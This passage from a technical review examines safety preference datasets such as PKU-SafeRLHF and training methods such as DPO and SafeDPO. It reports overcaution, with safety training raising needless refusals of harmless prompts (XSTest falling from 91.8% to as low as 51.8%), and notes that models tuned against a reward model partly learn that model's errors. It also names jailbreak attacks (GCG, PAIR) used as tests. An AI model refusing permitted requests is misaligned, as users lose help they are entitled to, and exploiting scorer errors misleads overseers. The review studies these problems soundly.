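If ε is right, the average of this loss over noisy data equals the average of the ordinary loss over clean data. In experiments that included Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, training with this loss was less affected by wrong preference labels than ordinary DPO was.

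Both losses address wrong labels, but they assume that every pair is equally likely to have the wrong winner. This assumption fails once the swap and drop rules have been applied. If 10% of the safety labels are wrong, the wrong response wins in 11% of the remaining pairs of the first type in the table above and in about 1% of the second type. When both responses in a pair are unsafe, neither order is right, so reversing the preference cannot fix the pair.

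The correction would have to come earlier, before the safety labels decide the winner. With an error rate of 10%, a recorded label counts with a weight of 1.125 and its opposite with a weight of −0.125. Multiplying the weights for the two responses gives the loss for each combination of labels. If the more helpful response B is marked unsafe and A safe, the loss is

$$1.266\,\ell(A \text{ wins}) - 0.125\,\ell(B \text{ wins}).$$

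Pairs with two unsafe labels also return to training, with small negative weights on both orders, because some of them are really mixed. Averaged over the possible label errors, the loss equals the one the true labels would give. The negative terms cause a practical problem, because a model can reduce the loss without limit by making a response that appears only in those terms ever less likely. The method also requires known error rates and assumes that errors are independent. Unlike a single ε for preferences, though, the correction still matches how safety labels go wrong.

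### What a high-confidence constraint guarantees

HC-RLHF, which Chittepu and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with a different uncertainty, which comes from testing a model on a limited number of responses. The average cost in that sample may be lower than the model's real average by chance. HC-RLHF trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit, then runs a safety test that adds a margin to the measured average to allow for this error.

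The same idea is easy to apply to a 5% limit on unsafe responses. If a sample of *n* responses has a measured unsafe share *q*, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the model's overall measured share, with 95% confidence, below

$$q + \sqrt{\frac{\log 20}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 responses and a measured share of 3%, the upper bound is about 4.2%, so the model passes. But this bounds the share of responses that the labels or the filter would mark as unsafe. If they miss 30% of unsafe responses and never mark a safe one as unsafe, then when 4.2% of responses are marked unsafe, 6% actually are. A larger sample shrinks the square-root term but does not correct for the missed responses.

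HC-RLHF measures harm with a cost model, so its guarantee covers sampling error but not wrong labels. Methods such as RAD, which limit the whole distribution of costs rather than just the average, also rely on a cost model. They can stop very safe responses from offsetting dangerous ones, but only if the cost model gives the dangerous ones high costs.

A developer could close part of the gap by having careful annotators check a random sample of the model's responses, including ones that the filter passed. The sample gives estimates of *m* and *f* for this model, and the bound can account for the uncertainty in both. This takes many labels when harm is rare. If 1% of the responses that the filter passes are unsafe, annotators must read about 100 of them to find one missed harm, and several thousand to estimate the rate with any precision.

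## What the data cover, and how the trained models are judged

Even perfect labels would describe only the answers in the dataset. The DPO loss for a pair depends only on how much training has changed the probabilities of its two recorded responses, so the network has to generalise from these pairs to everything else it might write. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are a narrow base for this because small Alpaca models wrote the answers, each record holds a single question, and most of the questions ask for something harmful.

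### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Many harmful questions in these datasets contain the word "kill." A model trained on them may learn to react to the word itself, even when a user asks how to kill a stuck computer process.

Let *w* = 1 if a prompt contains a dangerous-sounding word and *h* = 1 if the request is really harmful, with both 0 otherwise. Suppose training raises the score of a refusal over a direct answer by *aw* + *bh*. If *w* and *h* are always equal in the data, the preferences determine only the sum *a* + *b*. If that sum is 3, a model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 3 fits the data as well as one with *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, but the first answers the question about the computer process and the second refuses it. Records of harmless requests that contain a dangerous-sounding word (*w* = 1, *h* = 0) can distinguish the two.

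PKU-SafeRLHF contains some harmless questions. In one, a user whose coworker died in an office accident asks how to prove that they were not responsible. Qi and colleagues used this example to illustrate excessive caution. The Safe RLHF model replied that the user could not prove it, whereas the original Alpaca-7B had recommended a lawyer.

XSTest results show the same pattern. In the *Suan* experiments described earlier, both DPO and SafeDPO made refusals of safe prompts at least four times as common. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar increase after DPO on preference data that its own system generated. The share of safe responses rose from 96.0% to 97.0% on BeaverTails prompts and from 86.0% to 94.2% on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. But the share of XSTest prompts handled without needless refusal fell from 91.8% to 80.7%. With standard ways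 of selecting the training responses, safety reached 100%, while the XSTest figure dropped as low as 51.8%.

The size of the effect varies between models. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) trained several models on a different dataset, Egida, in which every preferred response is a refusal. On OR-Bench, a large set of safe prompts that look toxic, most models' refusal rates stayed fairly stable, but Llama-3.1-70B's rose above 20% with close to 4,000 training examples. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger model will learn on its own to distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones that look toxic.

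Ordinary harmless data may not fix the problem, because most of it lacks the dangerous-sounding words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the cues that provoke refusals from harmful training prompts and writes harmless requests containing the same cues. In a fine-tuning test on Llama 2, about 22,000 general Alpaca examples sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while 248 of the matched requests kept these refusals much lower and still improved safety. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the benefit for DPO is an extrapolation, but matched requests do supply the missing combination of *w* = 1 and *h* = 0.

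### Prompts with no safe answer on record

Suppose the reference model answers a dangerous prompt with B or C, both unsafe, 40% of the time each, and refuses the other 20% of the time. The file contains only B and C. With β = 1 and preferences of three to one for C, DPO should make C three times as likely as B. All of these models satisfy that condition:

| Model | B | C | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
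| First | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Second | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Third | 25% | 75% | 0% |

The pair gives no reason to prefer the second model to the third. Dropping the pair, as SafeDPO does, avoids training towards C, but the model being trained then learns nothing from the pair about this prompt and must learn from other prompts to refuse it.

Fewer prompts lack a safe answer than the number of pairs with two unsafe answers suggests. PKU-SafeRLHF has about six labelled answers per prompt, so a prompt whose recorded pair has two unsafe answers may well have a safe one among the others. A developer can pair that safe answer with an unsafe one. Nobody ranked the two for helpfulness, but the safety labels are enough to decide which is preferred.

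The remaining prompts still need a safe answer. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways to supply one. The first takes a refusal from a curated collection written by humans. The second uses a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to make the model refuse, and records that refusal as the preferred response. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training on them made it refuse too often and damaged its other abilities. Training on its own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects.

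### Answers from older and weaker models

The same mismatch affects the rest of the data when a developer uses them to train a newer model. The newer model might give a 60-token unsafe answer written by Alpaca an average log-probability of −2.5 per token, or −150 in total. If it gives its own wording of similar advice −0.5 per token, or −30 over the same length, its own version is e¹²⁰ times as likely. Making Alpaca's version a thousand times less likely would then change nothing that users see, unless the change carried over to the newer model's own wording.

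In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe this as a shift between the model that produced the data and the model in training. They sample new responses during training and rank them with reward models. This solves part of the problem, but the reward models must then rank text unlike their own training data.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that many safety DPO datasets reinforce refusals that the model would rarely produce naturally, so refusing becomes a shortcut. Its method uses reward and cost models to build pairs in which the preferred response is safe, helpful and typical of the model. The reward and cost models are needed only while building the data.

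Two further gaps in the data matter more as models improve. Under the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines, annotators were to treat questions that needed expert knowledge as impossible to label, and the models that wrote the answers were weak. The data therefore probably contain little competent technical help with dangerous projects, which leaves a cost model few examples to learn from. The data also contain no multi-turn conversations, a limitation that Dai and colleagues acknowledge for Safe RLHF. A user can split a harmful task into several innocent-looking questions, and each answer may deserve a safe label even though the whole conversation does not.

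### Does the safety training transfer?

The most direct evidence comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained three 7B chat models on 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, half with safe questions and half with unsafe ones. For unsafe questions, the preferred response was always the safe one. Their "DPO" therefore already learns to prefer safe answers, and SafeDPO differs from it mainly in its margin.

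The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model handled safely before training, after DPO, and after SafeDPO. StrongREJECT consists of direct harmful requests. GCG adds a computer-generated string meant to defeat the model's safety training. PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly.

| Model | StrongREJECT | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 80.5 → 84.0 / 86.5 | 97.4 → 93.5 / 90.9 | 58 → 76 / 68 |
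| Mistral-7B | 47.1 → 70.3 / 72.2 | 77.0 → 65.3 / 46.7 | 32 → 72 / 78 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67.5 → 78.9 / 80.5 | 75.4 → 90.5 / 79.2 | 44 → 56 / 52 |

Training on Alpaca's answers clearly helped other models refuse direct requests. Mistral, which started out least safe, improved the most, while Qwen2 had less room to improve. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed by less than two points.

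Protection against attacks was less reliable. Both methods made Qwen2 and Mistral more vulnerable to GCG, and SafeDPO did worse than DPO against it on all three models. The GCG percentages are consistent with a test of 495 prompts, so chance variation between prompts can't explain Mistral's fall from 77% to 47%. But if all the prompts carried the same attack string, the result depends heavily on that string. PAIR used only 50 prompts, so differences of ten percentage points are uncertain.

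Zhao and colleagues also found that how well a model fits the training pairs is a poor predictor of how well it handles new prompts. They estimated how much the prompt reduced the model's uncertainty about each response, then split the pairs in half by how much this reduction differed between the two responses. Training on the half with larger differences produced wider training margins but slightly worse safety on new prompts. For Mistral, the gap in safety was 1.3 points on StrongREJECT and 4 points, or only eight prompts, on the unsafe part of XSTest.

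The researchers' own method, B-DPO, reduces the weight of whichever response the model already connects more strongly with the prompt. It had the best safety score in every test, including 92.0% on StrongREJECT for Qwen2. But they used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so part of the gain from any of these methods could come from refusing more prompts overall, including safe ones. All three models have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, so the experiment doesn't establish how the data would affect a current frontier model.

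### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Suppose two models each give unsafe answers 5% of the time, but one model's unsafe answers are mildly rude and the other's are workable plans for mass harm. A limit on the share of unsafe answers does not distinguish between them. If a developer assigns harms of 1, 5 and 25 to PKU-SafeRLHF's three severity levels, the first model has an average harm of 0.05 per answer and the second 1.25. Choosing these weights is a value judgment, as is counting every unsafe answer equally.

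The harmlessness ranking recovers only part of the lost information. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so annotators never directly compare an insult in reply to one question with an attack plan in reply to another. Severity levels allow that comparison. The cost model still seems to learn some of this information, since Ji and colleagues report that its scores matched finer human safety grades well.

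Ji and colleagues used the severity levels to train a safety filter. The cost model in their RLHF experiments took only the yes-or-no labels. The filter assigned the right category, safe or one of the three levels, in 85% of cases, but the levels differed a lot:

| Severity | Share of such answers that the filter found | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 47% | 52% |
| Moderate | 85% | 77% |
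| Severe | 64% | 71% |

The filter missed 36% of severe answers, but it probably rated many of them as moderate, so the error is less serious than it sounds. These results are consistent with the untidy severity guidelines. Training on the severity levels would introduce considerable noise.

Such a method would be easy to write down. *BSO* subtracts the same penalty *C* from every unsafe response. With a separate penalty for each level, the target log-ratio between a minor and a severe response would shift towards the minor one by

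$$\frac{C_{\text{severe}} - C_{\text{minor}}}{\beta}.$$

The *BSO* paper lists its reliance on binary labels as a limitation and suggests richer safety annotations as future work. With such annotations, a pair of unsafe responses would be useful for training, though it still wouldn't show the model an acceptable answer.

Some recent methods use graded scores from a cost model instead. For their safety component, Qi and colleagues train on mixed pairs with the loss

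$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[g(y_s)-g(y_u)] - [c(y_u)-c(y_s)]\big),$$

where *y_s* is the safe response and *y_u* the unsafe one. In the first section's example, the costs of 2 and −2 give a margin of 4. If the unsafe response had a cost of only 0.5, the margin would be 2.5. SafeDPO would use the same margin in both cases. If the cost model disagrees with the recorded preference, Qi and colleagues set the margin to zero.

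On the Do-Not-Answer benchmark, this component's answers were safer than Alpaca-7B's in 85.1% of cases, compared with 74.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs. The same cost model set the margins and scored the answers, so this result alone can't show how much safer the answers really were.

### What an offline guarantee needs

Latham and Moharrami test their offline method on PKU-SafeRLHF and also prove a result about coverage. The method fits one score to each set of preferences, then searches for the λ at which the constrained score meets a required average, much like the one-shot dual method. With high probability, the true average falls short of the requirement by at most ε, plus an error that shrinks as the search continues. A cautious version raises the requirement by ε in advance, and either meets the true requirement or stops and reports that it cannot certify a solution.

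The proof makes four main assumptions:

- The reference model gives every possible response some probability.
- Each true score is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response.
- The recorded pairs differ in enough ways to determine all the weights.
- Some model exceeds the required average by a positive amount.

It also assumes a known distribution of prompts. The third assumption rules out the earlier example, in which dangerous words and harmful intent always occur together. Even when it holds, coverage can be poor. Up to a constant, the error is

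$$\varepsilon \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N s}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{2B}+e^{-2B}},$$

where *d* is the number of features, *N* the number of pairs, δ the permitted chance of failure and *B* a limit on the size of the weights. The quantity *s* measures how much the pairs vary in the direction they cover least. In the two-feature example, *s* is zero if no prompt combines a dangerous word with a harmless request. It is about 0.005 if 1% of prompts do, and about 0.19 if half do. The 1% dataset would therefore need roughly 38 times as many pairs as the balanced one for the same bound.

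For the simulation, Latham and Moharrami used Sentence-BERT to turn about 74,000 training pairs into lists of 768 numbers, and fitted the two scores. They maximised safety subject to a minimum for helpfulness, the reverse of the usual problem. They set the minimum at 70% of the way from the reference average to the best helpfulness score available from the recorded answers.

| | Reference, training data | Trained, training data | Trained, test data |
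|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | −1.90 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| Helpfulness score | −0.89 | −0.65 | −0.63 |
| Shortfall from the minimum | 0.2394 | 0.0006 | 0.0000 |

The algorithm worked as designed, including on new pairs. But it only divided probability between the two recorded answers to each prompt and generated no text, so if both answers were unsafe, it had to choose an unsafe one.

The reference probabilities also differed from Alpaca-7B's, because the researchers used the average log-probability per token rather than each answer's total. For example, two answers with averages of −1.0 and −1.5 would get probabilities of 62% and 38%. If both answers were 60 tokens long, Alpaca-7B would be about e³⁰ times as likely to generate the first as the second.

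The proof offers no useful guarantee for this experiment. The largest fitted set of weights has a size of about 116, which makes γ about 10⁻¹⁰¹ when used for *B*. The error bound then rises to its cap of 232, while helpfulness improved by only 0.24. Latham and Moharrami also derive a sharper bound, which may be less extreme. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover their adaptive step size and that the fitted scores don't measure people's true welfare. The same scores were used both to choose answers and to evaluate that choice.

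### Scoring models from the same project

Many larger experiments have a milder form of this problem. They score trained models with beaver-7b-unified-reward and beaver-7b-unified-cost, which were trained on a balanced mixture of preferences from all three Safe RLHF rounds. Dai and colleagues made these two scoring models to compare models quickly and consistently, and did not use them for their own training. The table gives accuracy on held-out preference data.

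| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The first-round safety figure is the suspiciously high one discussed in the previous section. The 85.83% figure is the relevant one for anyone using the unified cost model.

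The ranking accuracies understate how often the models are right, because the test labels contain mistakes. Under the assumptions used earlier, an annotator's helpfulness preference is right about 81% of the time, so a perfect model would match only about 81% of the labels. A match rate of 73.95% therefore corresponds to choosing the truly more helpful response about 89% of the time. The same calculation gives about 86% for the cost model. These estimates are probably somewhat too high, because a model trained on the annotators' labels is likely to share some of their mistakes.

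Averages over thousands of prompts can therefore rank two models reliably if the scoring errors are random. They are much less suited to establishing how safe a model is in absolute terms, because of the false alarms described in the previous section. If the cost model misjudges 14.2% of safe responses and 14.2% of unsafe ones, two models whose true unsafe shares are 0% and 5% would appear to have shares of 14.2% and 17.8%, which are in the right order but far too high.

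Errors that the scoring model shares with the training data do not average out. BSO trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and used the unified models to score answers to prompts from the same release. If the project's annotators consistently labeled one kind of harmful answer as safe, both the trained model and the scoring model could learn to treat it as safe. *PEO* (2025) similarly trained on BeaverTails-30K and evaluated with the first-round reward and cost models.

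Training and evaluation are most closely connected in Qi and colleagues' MidPO, which uses the unified models to set margins, relabel pairs and score the finished system. Training a model to raise a score rewards responses that the score overrates as well as responses that are better. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, and the two vary equally. If a developer picks responses only by score, half of the gain in score is real, and an independent judge would measure roughly that half.

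### How the results hold up with other judges

Qi and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the answers and measured how often each method beat Alpaca-7B. The table shows how many percentage points higher MidPO's win rate was than Safe RLHF's.

| Test prompts | Helpfulness, beaver | Helpfulness, GPT-4o | Safety, beaver | Safety, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer | 17.7 | 8.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
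| PKU-SafeRLHF | 22.8 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| WildGuardMix | 8.2 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 12.4 |

MidPO stays ahead in every comparison, but its helpfulness lead on all three sets is less than half as large under GPT-4o's scores as under the reward model's. This is roughly what one would expect if MidPO had partly learned the reward model's errors. The scoring rule, which counts ties as losses, may explain some of the drop. GPT-4o scores from 0 to 10 and probably produces many ties, which can shrink the gaps between methods.

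The two judges also disagree about how helpful Safe RLHF is on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. The beaver reward model rated it more helpful than Alpaca-7B in only 43.5% of cases, while GPT-4o did so in 59.6%. Counting ties as losses can't explain this gap, because it can only have lowered GPT-4o's figure. Safe RLHF ranked fourth of five methods for helpfulness under the reward model and second under GPT-4o.

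Two other judges, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, also rated MidPO above Safe RLHF on both qualities. The reported human evaluation should not count as additional support. Its six win rates for answers to 100 PKU-SafeRLHF questions match the DeepSeek-V3 results for WildGuardMix to the first decimal place, almost certainly because of a copying mistake.

When DeepSeek-V4 judged the Llama-3.2-3B models, BSO again ranked first on both helpfulness and safety. The BSO paper shows this result only as a plot, so readers can't calculate how much of the lead remained.

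Human judgments support the original Safe RLHF result. Dai and colleagues used Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into points, to compare their third-round model with Alpaca-7B.

| | Gain according to GPT-4 | Gain according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 245 | 364 |
| Harmlessness | 268 | 238 |

A gap of 364 points corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons, and a gap of 238 to about 80%. People and GPT-4 clearly agree on the direction of the gap. But the project's own crowdworkers provided the separate safety labels for these models, so this agreement is weaker evidence that outsiders would consider the answers safe.

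The instructions given to a new judge can also include the project's definition of harm. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 14 BeaverTails categories, and BSO's instructions to DeepSeek-V4 list all but controversial topics. Qi and colleagues also told GPT-4o to consider helpful information once an answer was safe, so their safety score partly measures helpfulness.

A test without harmless requests cannot show whether a model refuses too often, whichever judge is used. *DOG-DPO* (2026) points out that a model could lower its attack success rate simply by refusing more inputs of every kind. It therefore adds the 250 safe XSTest prompts to its evaluation and counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. The BSO paper warns that stronger safety training may cause needless refusals, but its evaluation does not test for them separately.
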